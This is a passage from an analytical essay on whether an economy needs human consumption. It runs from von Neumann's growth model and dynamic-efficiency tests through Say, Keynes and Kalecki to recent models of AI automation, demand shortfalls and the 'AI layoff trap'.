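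For iron and coal, the condition has two parts:

$$1 - 0.2 > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-0.2)(1-0.1) - 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6 > 0$$

The first part means that iron production doesn't directly use up more iron than it makes. The second adds the iron that it uses up indirectly. A unit of iron takes 0.2 units of iron directly, and supplying its 0.4 units of coal takes about 0.13 more. That comes to a third of a unit, so two thirds are left over. With more goods there are more inequalities of this kind, one for each good. (They require the leading principal minors of $I - A$ to be positive, where $A$ is the table of inputs and $I$ is the identity matrix.)

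An economy that meets the condition is viable, which means, according to San José State University course notes, that it can supply any list of final goods. The condition is the same whether the list consists of cooking pots for people or furnaces for more ironworks, because it requires only that there be a surplus, regardless of who gets it.

The condition can also fail over time. Miners extract the best ore first, and poorer ore takes more energy to smelt. If a unit of iron came to need 2.4 units of coal instead of 0.4, the second expression would fall to zero and growth would stop, even if nobody consumed anything.

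Von Neumann assumed that natural resources, like labour, can expand without limit. That assumption fails quickly when growth is fast. A mineral that would last 1,000 years at today's rate of use would last about ten if use doubled every year. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the economy's entire output, though manufacturers would use less of both metals as prices rose. These limits would slow growth just as much in an economy that made only food.

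Labour has been the other main limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that factories have always needed people to work alongside the machines, so adding more machines eventually adds little output. This is why the usual growth models, unlike von Neumann's, allow for too many machines.

### The golden rule

In a made-up economy with a fixed number of workers, each worker has $k$ machines and produces $\sqrt{k}$ units of output a year. Output can be machines or consumer goods, and 5% of the machines wear out every year. If the number of machines stays constant, people can consume whatever is left after replacing the worn-out ones:

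| Machines per worker | Output | Replacement machines | Left to consume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 6 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 256 | 16 | 12.8 | 3.2 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Consumption is highest with 100 machines per worker. The economist Edmund Phelps called the level that maximizes consumption the golden rule in 1961. He presented it in a fable about the kingdom of Solovia, in which a man named Oiko Nomos wins a prize for guessing the best saving rate, according to the HET Website. Several other economists, including Maurice Allais and Joan Robinson, reached the same result around the same time.

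In a growing economy, new workers need machines too, so the rule is slightly more complicated. Ball and Mankiw (2021), in *Market Power in Neoclassical Growth Models*, state it as

$$f'(k) - \delta = n + g$$

Here $f'(k)$ is the output that one more machine adds, $\delta$ is the share of machines that wears out each year, and $n + g$ is the economy's growth rate, from population and technology together. When an extra machine adds less output than $\delta + n + g$, the economy has too many machines.

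An economy above the golden rule is dynamically inefficient, meaning that people could consume more in some periods without consuming less in any other. The people with 256 machines each could stop replacing some of them and immediately raise their consumption from 3.2 to 5. They could keep it there forever, since they would never have fewer than 100 machines each.

In the last row, the economy produces more than in any other row, but all of its output goes into replacing machines. This is terrible for people, but it is a steady state, so it could go on indefinitely. The iron-and-coal economy with no consumption is also dynamically inefficient, because people could take a single lump of coal in some year and be better off without ever consuming less. Inefficiency here is measured only by human consumption.

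In 1965, Peter Diamond showed that a competitive economy can settle above the golden rule, with too many machines, even when everyone in it cares only about their own consumption. Young people in his model earn wages and save part of them for old age, when they can't work. If they have few other ways to save, they keep buying machines even at a poor return, and the total can easily exceed what would be best for all generations.

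### Whether rich countries invest too much

Interest rates don't show whether this has happened in real economies. From 1926 to 1986, US Treasury bills returned 0.3% a year after inflation, well below the economy's growth rate, which seems to indicate too much capital. But estimates based on company profits put the return on capital at about 10%, which indicates the opposite.

Abel, Mankiw and colleagues (1989), in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, proposed a test that avoids choosing between these rates. They compared the income capital generates with the amount the economy invests, to see whether the capital sector is "a spout or a sink". If capital income always exceeds investment by a clear margin, the economy is efficient. If investment always exceeds capital income, people could cut investment once, consume the difference, and never have to make up for it, because the effect on the capital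 stock would fade over time.

They applied the test to US national accounts for 1929 to 1985, counting two thirds of self-employed people's income as pay for work. Capital income exceeded investment in every year. The gap was narrowest in 1973, when capital income was 25.6% of gross national product and investment was 17.6%. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan also clearly passed the test for 1960 to 1984. Japan invested a much larger share of its output than the United States, 28% in 1984, but its capital income was also higher, at 38%.

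Abel and his co-authors acknowledged some weaknesses. Their figures for capital income included rent on land, which nobody produced by investing, and might have included monopoly profits. They judged that neither was large enough to change the American result, but noted that land might matter more in Japan. The test also strictly requires the gap to persist forever, which no data can show.

Geerolf's *Reassessing Dynamic Efficiency* (2018) repeated the test with newer OECD data, which better cover the income of small unincorporated businesses. Much of that income is pay for work. Geerolf also used separate land figures for each country. Abel and his co-authors had only an American estimate of land rent, about 5% of income, while Geerolf had an estimate of around 17% for Japan.

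With these corrections, no advanced economy clearly passes, and Japan and South Korea clearly fail. Geerolf finds the test inconclusive for most countries, because their capital income exceeds investment in some years and not in others. He gives less weight to the result for South Korea, which was still catching up with richer countries and might have had good reason to invest heavily.

The American result is still disputed. Geerolf calculates that the United States fails too if his figures overstate its capital income by another 3% of GDP. Ball and Mankiw reach the opposite conclusion by allowing for market power, since firms that charge high markups invest less. With a typical markup of 20%, they estimate the return on additional capital at over 8%, far above the growth rate.

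Another argument is that land rules out overinvestment altogether. If interest rates were expected to stay below growth rates forever, land would become infinitely valuable, so savers would bid up its price instead of building too many machines. But İmrohoroğlu (2023) finds in *MPK < g* that a 6.18% tax on land sales is enough to bring overinvestment back in his model of the US economy.

The answer has limited bearing on the necessity claim, because an economy can pass the 1989 test even if its production doesn't mostly serve people. An iron-and-coal economy in which people consume 1% of output and reinvest 99% passes easily, since capital income equals the whole output and exceeds investment every period. But if Geerolf is right about Japan, a large market economy kept adding capital that its consumers would have been better off without, and competition for their spending did not prevent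 it.

### What the models leave out

Von Neumann assumed in his model that owners reinvest everything. In the golden-rule models, people save a fixed share of income, and all their savings become new machines. Luxemburg complained that Tugan-Baranovsky's tables gave owners no reason to invest, and her complaint applies to both kinds of model.

In Diamond's model, people save in order to consume when they are old, but this relies on wages. The old sell their shares in firms to the young, who pay for them out of what they earn. If machines did all the work, the young could buy the shares only with money they inherited or received from the government. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) makes a related distinction between machines that can technically copy themselves and a machine economy that can sustain itself financially. It cites Sachs and Kotlikoff, who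 show that automation can reduce later investment by cutting the incomes workers save from.

The models also leave out mistaken expectations. In balanced growth, next year looks like this year on a larger scale, so nobody needs to guess. Von Neumann proved that a balanced path exists, but not that owners would find it. Suppose an economy starts with 120 units of iron and 80 of coal. If its owners use every unit, they get 120 units of iron and 320 of coal, and at least 80 units of coal have no possible use in the following period. To avoid this, they would have to anticipate what other firms will need later and leave some iron idle now.

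Finally, von Neumann's model has no money. He wrote that his results seemed reasonable because he had "eliminated all monetary complications". Owners in the model therefore can't hold on to cash. In Bukharin's closed loop, doing so could leave both coal and iron unsold.

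## When saving fails to become investment

Someone who sells iron and keeps the cash takes money out of the circular flow. The French economist Jean-Baptiste Say, in *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), thought people rarely do this for long. In his view, producers hurry to sell their goods before they lose value, and are just as eager to spend the money because it can lose value too. Each new product therefore creates a market for other products of equal value. This is Say's law, often shortened to "supply creates its own demand". If it holds, the realization problem disappears, and it doesn't matter whether workers or owners receive the income.

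### The dispute over general gluts

Say imagined a tradesman who complains that he can't sell his woollens because money is scarce. Say answered that a farmer will buy more woollens after a good harvest, and none if his crops fail. The farmer pays in money, but he got it by selling crops, and the tradesman will soon spend it on materials or food. So the tradesman really lacks customers who have produced something themselves.

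Say accepted that there could be too much of one product, but thought this happened when there was too little of others. He expected high profits to draw producers towards the scarce goods unless something held them back. Sismondi's counterexample was the mass of English manufactures that nobody abroad would buy. Say replied that Brazil would have bought them if it had produced enough to pay for them, and he blamed Brazil's monopolies and England's import duties. Tugan-Baranovsky's theory that crises occur when firms make goods in the wrong proportions is close to Say's view.

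Thomas Malthus took Sismondi's side, and his worry is closer to the one about AI. If landlords and capitalists cut their consumption and put the money into production, there will be more goods to sell and less spending by the people who could most easily afford them. He thought saving could go too far in this way, and that a country needed some people who consume without making goods, such as landlords and their servants.

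David Ricardo, in *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), held that accumulating capital can't permanently lower profits unless something permanently raises wages. He expected the rising cost of growing food to raise wages, but he didn't think a lack of customers could lower profits. In his view, saving is also a way of spending, because a capitalist who saves \$100 uses it to hire workers, and the workers buy bread.

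Ricardo's argument also works if the capitalist buys machines instead, as in Tugan-Baranovsky's example. It fails if the capitalist keeps the \$100 and buys nothing.

One version of Say's law can't fail, but it is of little use. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, the economist Laurence Kotlikoff illustrates it with Joe, who makes shoes, and Sally, who makes pizza. If they trade, supply equals demand. If they don't, we can say that Joe "demands" his own shoes, though he still has no buyer. Kotlikoff adds that if Joe and Sally each doubt that the other will buy, both may stop making shoes and pizza and pick berries instead.

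### Keynes and the skipped dinner

John Maynard Keynes built a theory around this doubt in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936). Firms decide how many people to hire by estimating what they can sell, and Keynes called the total spending they expect at their chosen level of output "effective demand". When people's incomes rise, they consume part of the increase, a share called the marginal propensity to consume, and save the rest. So as an economy produces more, the gap between output and consumption grows, and investment has to fill it.

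Suppose people spend \$20 plus 75% of their income on consumption, and firms invest \$5. Everything sells if

$$Y = 20 + 0.75Y + 5$$

which gives an output of \$100. People consume \$95 and save \$5. Now they become thriftier and spend only \$15 plus 75% of their income. If firms still invest \$5, output falls to \$80, and people consume \$75 and save \$5. They tried to save more and ended up saving the same amount out of a smaller income.

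Most economists before Keynes expected interest rates to turn saving into investment. If people save more, there is more money to lend, so interest rates fall and firms borrow more to invest. Keynes objected that someone who skips dinner today doesn't book a dinner for next week or order boots for next year instead. The restaurant loses a sale now, and nobody learns of a future sale to prepare for. Keynes also saw interest as the payment people require to part with cash. If they are nervous and want to hold cash, the rate may stay too high for firms to invest enough.

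Parts of the *General Theory* come close to the necessity claim. Keynes wrote that capital doesn't exist apart from consumption, and that a lasting fall in people's willingness to consume must also weaken the demand for capital. But he also thought ancient Egypt was lucky to have pyramids to build. Nobody consumes what a pyramid provides, so a second one is as good as the first, unlike a second railway from London to York, which earns less than the first. So Keynes thought production needs people who keep spending, but they can sustain it by buying things that no living person uses.

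### Profits without wages

The Polish economist Michał Kalecki reached some of Keynes's results independently, in work he published from 1933 on. One of them is about profits. In an economy without government or foreign trade, all income is either wages ($W$) or profits ($P$), and all final spending is workers' consumption ($C_w$), owners' consumption ($C_k$) or investment ($I$):

$$W + P = C_w + C_k + I$$

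If workers spend everything they earn, $C_w = W$, and the two cancel:

$$P = C_k + I$$

Profits equal what owners consume plus what they invest. The equation holds whichever side determines the other. Kalecki reasoned that owners can decide how much to spend but not how much to earn, so their spending must determine their profits. This is true only of owners as a group. An individual owner who buys a yacht is poorer by its price, and the money goes to the builder and his suppliers.

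Suppose wages are \$60, owners consume \$25 and they invest \$15. Profits are \$40 and output is \$100. Then machines replace every worker. Firms lose the \$60 of sales they made to workers, but they also save \$60 of wages. If owners go on spending \$40, profits are still \$40, so owners as a group lose nothing. But many bakeries and other businesses that sold to workers close, and output falls to \$40 unless owners spend more.

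This weakens the most reassuring part of the necessity claim, that owners would need to get money back to people to protect their own profits. Owners could gain from such transfers if somebody else paid for them. If a government borrows \$10 and gives it to people who have lost their jobs, and those people spend all of it, profits rise by \$10. If the government instead raises the \$10 by taxing the owners, and the owners don't cut their own spending, they only get back in sales what they paid in tax.

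In a 1967 essay, Kalecki agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that enough investment can make up for workers' low consumption, and with Luxemburg that nothing guarantees this investment. He remarked that capitalists do many things as a class but don't invest as a class. Each looks at his own prospects, and if customers are disappearing, those prospects may look poor to all capitalists at once.

### An island with satiated owners

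In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* (2026), the economist Alex Imas imagines an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. The workers spend all their wages. The owners are rich, but each wants only ten fish and ten coconuts a day. Somebody invents nets that fish by themselves, and the workers move to the coconut groves. They may even be better off, since fish is now cheap. Then somebody invents a coconut harvester, and the workers have no other work to move to. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200 and nobody else can pay.

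Imas then puts this into a small model. Workers spend 90% of each extra dollar they earn, and owners spend 20%. Everyone together also has some baseline consumption that doesn't depend on income. Before automation, labour's share of income is 0.60, so the average propensity to consume out of an extra dollar is $0.60 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.20 = 0.62$. Baseline consumption is 38, and output is

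$$\frac{38}{1 - 0.62} = 100$$

After automation, the labour share is 0.05, and the propensity falls to $0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.235$. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to 40. Output is now

$$\frac{40}{1 - 0.235} \approx 52$$

Output falls in steps. At an output of 100, people would spend only 63.5. Firms cut production to 63.5, which lowers incomes, so people spend 54.9. This continues until output is about 52.

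This version of the model excludes investment. Money that owners don't spend on consumption drops out of the model, and firms can sell only what people consume. Imas calls this a strong assumption and makes it only to show the effect of moving income from workers to owners.

The result also depends heavily on how much more people buy when prices fall. With his numbers, we can work out how far the labour share has to drop before output falls below 100:

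| Baseline consumption after automation | Output falls if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | never |

With Imas's own figure of 40 for baseline consumption, the economy shrinks if the labour share falls from 60% to just under 57%. His argument that the labour share would have to collapse is true in the lower rows of the table. If baseline consumption rises to 80, output doesn't fall even when workers earn nothing.

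His evidence for satiation is that the price of artificial light fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s, but people did not use 40,000 times as much. A reader of the essay replied, without giving a source, that consumption per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. If that is roughly right, people spent about a third as much on light as before, but their demand for it was slow to satiate.

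The figure of 20% for owners is also an assumption. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a much lower figure, about 1.6 cents of consumption per extra dollar of AI profits that reaches people through the value of their shares. It uses this figure to test how sensitive its results are, not as an estimate. The 20% applies to yearly income and the 1.6 cents to wealth, and people usually spend less out of a dollar of wealth than out of a dollar of yearly income.

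### A floor under interest rates

In Imas's second version, firms invest 15% of output, so before automation, when output is 100, people consume 85. These figures fit a baseline consumption of 23, since $23 + 0.62 \times 100 = 85$. After the labour share drops to 0.05, people with a combined income of 100 would consume only 46.5, and investment would have to rise to 53.5 to keep output at 100.

Lower interest rates are supposed to bring saving and investment into balance, because they make borrowing cheaper for firms and saving less attractive for owners. The natural rate is the interest rate that would balance the two with the economy at full capacity. If owners want to save a lot and firms see little to invest in, the natural rate may be below zero. But a central bank can't push rates far below zero, because savers would rather hold cash than pay a bank to keep their money.

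Once interest rates hit this floor, output has to fall instead. If firms keep investing 15% of whatever they produce, it settles at

$$\frac{23}{1 - 0.235 - 0.15} \approx 37$$

Gries and Naudé (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Jobs, Inequality and Productivity*, quoted a definition of secular stagnation in which people want to save more than firms want to invest, pushing down real interest rates (rates after inflation) and leaving output below its potential or growing slowly. They noted that growth models with AI almost never allowed for weak demand, and they built one that did to explain why wages and productivity were growing so slowly in rich countries while AI advanced rapidly.

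Output falls further with investment than without it because firms in the second version invest in proportion to their sales. When sales drop, investment drops too, from 15 to less than 6. If firms invested 15 regardless, output would be about 50, and if they invested 53.5, it would stay at 100. The fall to 37 therefore assumes that firms base their investment on current sales, but they don't do this when they expect a new technology to pay off later.

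### The case against demand collapse

In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked the two economists about a widely read scenario from Citrini, in which AI puts office workers out of their jobs and causes a recession. Imas works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, and Trammell is head of economics at the research group Epoch. Imas said that the economy shrinks only if the owners both reach a hard limit, where they have had enough and won't spend any more, and have savings that don't become investment.

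Trammell had told him that the essay was "pretty dumb", because these conditions are so implausible. Imas answered that he had meant to show exactly that. Patel found the second condition especially hard to believe, because it would mean that artificial general intelligence exists and nobody wants to build more data centres or chip factories to run it.

Imas's essay also gives reasons to doubt the first condition. People keep finding new things to want, such as air conditioning, foreign travel and video games, and AI could add life extension or virtual worlds, which rich owners might spend a lot on. He expects automation to be gradual and thinks political pressure would bring more social insurance or a public investment fund before output fell. He concludes that weak demand will probably slow growth but not reverse it.

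Patel makes a strong argument that investment in data centres can sustain production, but that investment would not sustain human consumption. If owners put 53.5 into data centres, output stays at 100 and every firm finds a buyer. People consume only 46.5 instead of 85, and those who have lost their wages can't buy any more than before. An economy that avoids collapse in this way is evidence against the necessity claim.

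The investment would also have to keep paying off. Imas says later in the interview that if people have enough of what machines can make, the return on building more machines will fall, and the rich will consume more because they gain less by investing. But they will consume more only if they still want something, and the owners on his island won't eat an eleventh coconut whatever the return on harvesters. So the first condition makes the second more likely.

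### A slump without satiation

In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, a Pompeu Fabra University working paper, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) show that output can fall even if neither condition holds. In their model, owners keep investing and never reach a hard limit on consumption, but they also value wealth for itself. Workers spend everything they earn. AI lets capital take over more tasks, which raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and means the economy could produce 10% more. But wages adjust slowly, so if spending is too low, firms lay people off.

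If the central bank keeps the real interest rate where it was, output falls to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of about 7%. Kalecki's equation, in which capital income equals owners' consumption plus investment, shows why. Suppose output starts at 100 and capital income at 40. At an unchanged interest rate, nothing in the model makes owners consume and invest more in total, so capital income stays at 40. But 40 is now 43% of output instead of 40%, so output must be about 93. Workers' income falls from 60 to about 53.

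In this model, investment stays the same when machines become able to do more. Firms want more machines for each unit they sell, but they expect to sell fewer units, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each firm still has a reason to automate, because it saves on wages and loses few customers by laying off its own workers.

If the central bank sets rates to keep everyone employed, the same technology produces a boom. At first the extra output consists of machines, and workers' consumption falls. Output eventually rises to 110, and workers get 57% of it, or about 63. With the same machines, workers end up with either 53 or 63, depending on the interest rate.

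Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to this policy. In the first years, machines displace workers without raising productivity much, so full employment requires lower real wages. Because nominal wages fall slowly, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank may have to choose between inflation and unemployment. After the investment boom, weak consumption lowers the natural interest rate. If it falls below zero, the economy is in a liquidity trap, in which the central bank can't lower rates enough to bring output up to potential.

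They suggest that governments tax owners to subsidise employment. The subsidy would lower firms' costs, which reduces inflation, and raise the incomes of people who spend what they earn. This policy suits an economy that still employs most people. In Imas's example, where wages are 5% of income, there is much less employment to subsidise, and most of the money would have to reach people another way.

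Fornaro and Wolf don't predict a slump, and they describe their numbers as highly speculative. They note that AI might also speed up scientific discovery, and that the prospect of faster growth would encourage both investment and spending by owners. Their result is still more worrying than Imas's in one respect, because a slump needs only a shift of three percentage points and a central bank that doesn't or can't respond.

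### When people save too little

In "Robots Are Us", a paper by Seth Benzell, Kotlikoff, Guillermo Lagarda and Jeffrey Sachs, output falls for the opposite reason. As in Diamond's model, people save when young and spend their savings when old, and each period lasts 30 to 40 years. Young people either write code, which machines use to make goods, or provide services that only humans can, which the paper calls prayers.

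At first, code is useless after one period. Then an advance makes it last longer, so new code becomes more valuable. Firms compete for coders, wages rise, and the young save more. But old code piles up, and new coders have to compete with programs whose authors have retired or died. For example, nobody needs to hire people to write a chess program that can beat humans, because one already exists. Coders go back to the other job, saying prayers, and wages fall in both. The young then save less, and since their savings pay for the next generation's machines, the stock of machines shrinks.

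Imas summarises one of the paper's simulations, in which people save at a low rate and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises to 70%. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below its starting level. The stock of physical capital falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same advance leaves people permanently better off.

Kotlikoff describes this as demand destroying supply, since the young can't afford the capital they would otherwise buy. Output in "Robots Are Us" is low because too few machines exist, whereas on Imas's island the machines sit idle because nobody can pay for what they make. Kotlikoff says journals kept rejecting "Robots Are Us" as too conjectural.

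*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) uses a related model by the same group and also finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm the young and later generations when people save little. In some cases, a small improvement in robots does harm while a large one does good. The paper finds that governments can make every generation better off by moving income between them.

The remedies for too little spending and too little saving can conflict, because the first problem calls for giving money to people who will spend it and the second for giving it to people who will save it. Imas prefers to give everyone a stake in capital that they can't sell, which would provide some spending and some saving.

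Much of the result in "Robots Are Us" comes from its assumption that old people spend everything they own before they die. Imas notes that in a model where people live forever, a shortage of capital raises interest rates, which leads people to save more until the shortage ends. A rich family or company that keeps reinvesting from one generation to the next could have a similar effect. It would supply and own the machines that the young can't afford.

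## Why firms may automate away their own customers

If a town's seven bakeries replace their staff with machines, fewer people in the town can afford bread. All seven owners may know this, but an owner who replaces a worker saves the worker's whole wage and bears only about a seventh of the resulting fall in bread sales, because the worker bought from the other bakeries too. Economists call the loss to the other six bakeries a demand externality.

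In Falk and Tsoukalas's model in "The AI Layoff Trap" (2026), firms automate so much that their own profits suffer, even when every owner foresees the harm. This is a problem for the hopeful version of the necessity claim, in which owners keep people's incomes up because they need them as customers.

### Seven firms and their workers

The model has $N$ identical firms that sell the same product. A worker costs $w$ per task and AI costs $c$, so automating a task saves $s = w - c$. A displaced worker finds other income, from a new job or a benefit, that replaces a share $\eta$ of the lost wage. Workers spend a share $\lambda$ of their income on what these firms sell. For each task that any firm automates, the firms together lose sales of

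$$\ell = \lambda(1-\eta)w$$

The firms share all sales equally, so the one that automated the task loses only $\ell/N$.

Some tasks are easy to hand over to AI and others are hard. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that once a firm has automated a share $\alpha$ of its tasks, converting the next one costs $k\alpha$. The firm stops when this cost equals what it gains from the next task, $k\alpha = s - \ell/N$, so it automates

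$$\alpha = \frac{s-\ell/N}{k}$$

Someone who owned all the firms would count the whole loss of sales, and would stop at

$$\alpha = \frac{s-\ell}{k}$$

Suppose a worker costs \$1 per task and AI costs \$0.30. Workers spend half their income on the firms' products, displaced workers recover 30% of their pay, $k$ is 1 and there are seven firms. Automating a task saves a firm 70 cents before conversion costs, but it reduces the firms' sales by 35 cents, or 5 cents each. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn the highest profit if each automated 35%. The last task a firm automates costs 65 cents to convert and 5 cents in lost sales, so the firm gains nothing, while its rivals lose 30 cents in total.

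We can also work out what a firm earns if it holds back alone. The table shows its profit in cents per task, compared with a world in which nobody automates:

| | The other six automate 35% | The other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| This firm automates 35% | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| This firm automates 65% | +10.6 | +1.6 |

Whatever the others do, each firm earns 4.5 cents more by automating 65%, so all seven do it and earn 1.6 cents each instead of 6.1. Workers lose more, since their income, including what displaced workers recover, is 54.5 cents per task instead of 75.5.

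This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement to stop at 35% wouldn't solve it because each firm would gain by breaking it. If four of the firms kept an agreement among themselves, they would automate 50%, while the other three would stay at 65%. Competition makes the problem worse, since a monopolist would stop at 35%, two rivals would each automate about 53%, and a hundred would each automate nearly 70%.

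The result is worse if converting tasks costs nothing, workers spend all their income on the firms' products, and displaced workers find no other income. Automating a task then saves a firm 70 cents but reduces sales across all the firms by \$1. The owners as a group would do best if no firm automated anything, but each firm automates every task because it bears only 14 cents of the lost sales.

Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, because AI saves less when workers are cheaper. But in the model they remove it completely only when they get close to the cost of AI, which is 30 cents here. By then even the workers who kept their jobs have little to spend. Better AI doesn't remove the incentive either, because every firm hopes to use its higher output per task to take sales from its rivals. Falk and Tsoukalas concede that they count only money. The model leaves out the benefit to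 buyers when better AI makes the product cheaper and the same income buys more of it.

### What would change a firm's decision

Falk and Tsoukalas judge policies by whether they close the gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profit. Their formulas give these figures for the seven firms:

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit |
|---|---|---|
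| None | 65% | 35% |
| Basic income for everyone | 65% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 61% | 35% |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 65% of their pay | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of 30 cents on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises every firm's sales, but by the same amount whether or not the firm automates. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the most profitable. Giving workers a share of profits helps slightly because they spend some of it on the firms' products. But no firm would do this voluntarily, because if it gives its workers \$1, they spend 50 cents of it on the product, and the firm gets a seventh of that, about 7 cents.

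Retraining also narrows the gap. Firms automate slightly more, but less of that automation is excessive because displaced workers keep more of their spending power. If those workers recovered all of their pay, the gap would close at 70% automation. If they moved to better-paid work, firms would automate too little.

The 30-cent automation tax works because it equals what the other six firms lose when one firm automates a task. In practice, a government would have to find out how much each firm automates, and firms could move the work abroad if only one country had the tax. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge both problems. They also say that their comparison leaves out administrative costs and politics, and that their basic income result applies to an equal, unconditional payment, not to every design.

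The paper's test also doesn't measure whether people can still buy things. A basic income fails it because firms go on automating, but recipients can still buy bread. A society that wanted only to preserve human demand could let firms automate 65% of tasks and raise the basic income.

### If the owners spend their profits

In the basic model, owners spend nothing on the firms' products. aiwithmike, in *When Local Optimization Breaks Global Demand*, a newsletter post, criticises this assumption, along with the single closed sector and the identical firms. Falk and Tsoukalas had already relaxed the assumption in an extension, where owners spend part of their profits in the sector. The share that maximises joint profit stays at 35%, and the firms' choice changes as follows:

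| Share of profits that owners spend in the sector | Share that firms automate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 65% |
| 20% | 64% |
| 50% | 61% |
| 90% | 48% |

Excessive layoffs reduce total profits, so owners who spend their profits also buy less. Each firm therefore loses a little more by automating, but it still shares that loss with six others. The gap closes only if owners spend everything they earn on this one sector's products, which is hard to imagine.

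So the result depends more on the boundary around the sector than on how little the owners spend. The seven firms pay 30 cents per task for AI, and they also pay to convert the tasks. In the model, this money leaves the sector for good, but in a whole economy it becomes someone else's sales. By Kalecki's equation, total profits equal what owners consume plus what they invest, so if the AI suppliers spend the money on building data centres, the profits that bakers lose can go to builders.

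Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one sector understates the problem, since a laid-off baker also stops buying shoes. They are right, but they count only the losses that spread to other sectors, not the gains of the firms that sell computing. Their model explains well how firms that sell to workers could ruin their own market, but it is less convincing as an explanation of a fall in all profits at once.

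The trap also applies only while people are still losing their wages. Once nobody earns a wage, no firm can deprive its rivals of customers by laying people off. The newsletter Unpopular Front quotes a version of the abstract that describes "a transitioning economy".

### The Citrini scenario

A story about the same kind of loop alarmed investors in February 2026. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is written as an investor memo dated June 2028 and is labelled "a scenario, not a prediction". In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, share prices have fallen 38% from their peak, and workers' share of national income has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years.

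Companies in the scenario lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The laid-off workers buy less, which shrinks the profits of companies that sell to them, so those companies cut more staff and buy more AI. In the same scenario, ServiceNow, a software company that charges customers for each employee who uses its product, loses 15% of those fees when its customers cut 15% of their staff, and responds by laying off 15% of its own.

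Citrini Research uses an example to explain why weak sales don't slow automation. A company used to spend \$100 million a year on employees and \$5 million on AI, and now spends \$70 million and \$20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total costs have fallen by \$15 million, so it can afford more AI even if its sales drop somewhat.

But the scenario's account of where the money goes is incomplete. Of the \$30 million that employees lose, the AI supplier receives \$15 million and the company keeps the rest until its sales fall. Total spending falls only if the supplier and the company's owners spend less of that money than the employees would have. In the scenario, the biggest cloud companies spend \$150–200 billion on data centres every quarter.

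The scenario's more original idea is that office workers account for a disproportionate share of consumer spending. Citrini Research says that the top tenth of American earners account for more than half of it, and estimates that losing 2% of office jobs would cut spending on non-essentials by 3–4%. Well-paid people also have savings, so they can keep spending for a few months after losing their jobs, which delays the fall in consumption. Many also have mortgages that lenders approved assuming their salaries would continue. If these borrowers fall behind, banks lend less and house prices drop, which adds a financial crisis to the loss of wages.

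The memo calls output that never circulates through the consumer economy "Ghost GDP". Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models the memo's scenario in what he describes as a stress test, not a forecast. He defines Ghost GDP as the growth of output minus the growth of total wages, so if output grows by 5% and wages by 2%, Ghost GDP is 3 percentage points. This definition is precise, but it only measures how fast income is shifting away from workers. It doesn't show that output has stopped circulating, because the people who receive the other income may be spending it all.

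Three forces change labour's share of income in Chen's model: firms replace workers with AI, weak sales push them to replace more, and new kinds of work appear. If new work appears quickly enough, labour's share doesn't fall. If it appears more slowly, the share settles at a lower level, or drops to zero if AI also improves faster than a certain threshold and governments don't step in.

The threshold needs some caution because, in the equation Chen's short proof derives it from, faster replacement of workers makes the labour share more stable, the opposite of what he concludes. His weaker point, that the outcome depends on whether new work appears faster than existing work is lost, doesn't rely on the threshold.

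### Whether cheaper services make up for lost wages

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman accepted that AI might disrupt many businesses but rejected the idea that this would cause a recession. People who lose from AI will spend less, he wrote, but AI will also lower prices, leaving everyone else with more to spend. Streaming wiped out video rental shops within a few years without causing a slump. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Brian Albrecht similarly complained that Citrini describes the layoffs but never considers what happens to the price of the work those people used to do.

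For example, suppose the people of a town pay accountants \$100,000 a year, and then AI starts doing the same work for \$20,000. The accountants lose \$100,000 of income. The AI supplier gains \$20,000, and the accountants' former clients have \$80,000 to spend on restaurants and new kitchens, so total spending doesn't have to fall. If there is too little competition to bring the price down, the \$80,000 goes to the AI supplier or its owners, who will probably spend less of it on consumption than the clients would.

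This is a good argument as long as most of the clients still have jobs. Krugman claims only that disrupting *part* of the economy won't reduce overall demand. If AI also replaces the cooks and the kitchen fitters, cheap accounting doesn't help them much, because their incomes have fallen too, and those with no income can't buy it at any price.

In a comment that the journalist Josh Barro published, Brad DeLong asks why consumption would collapse if large productivity gains raised most people's real incomes. It wouldn't, but the two sides disagree about whether AI will raise most people's incomes.

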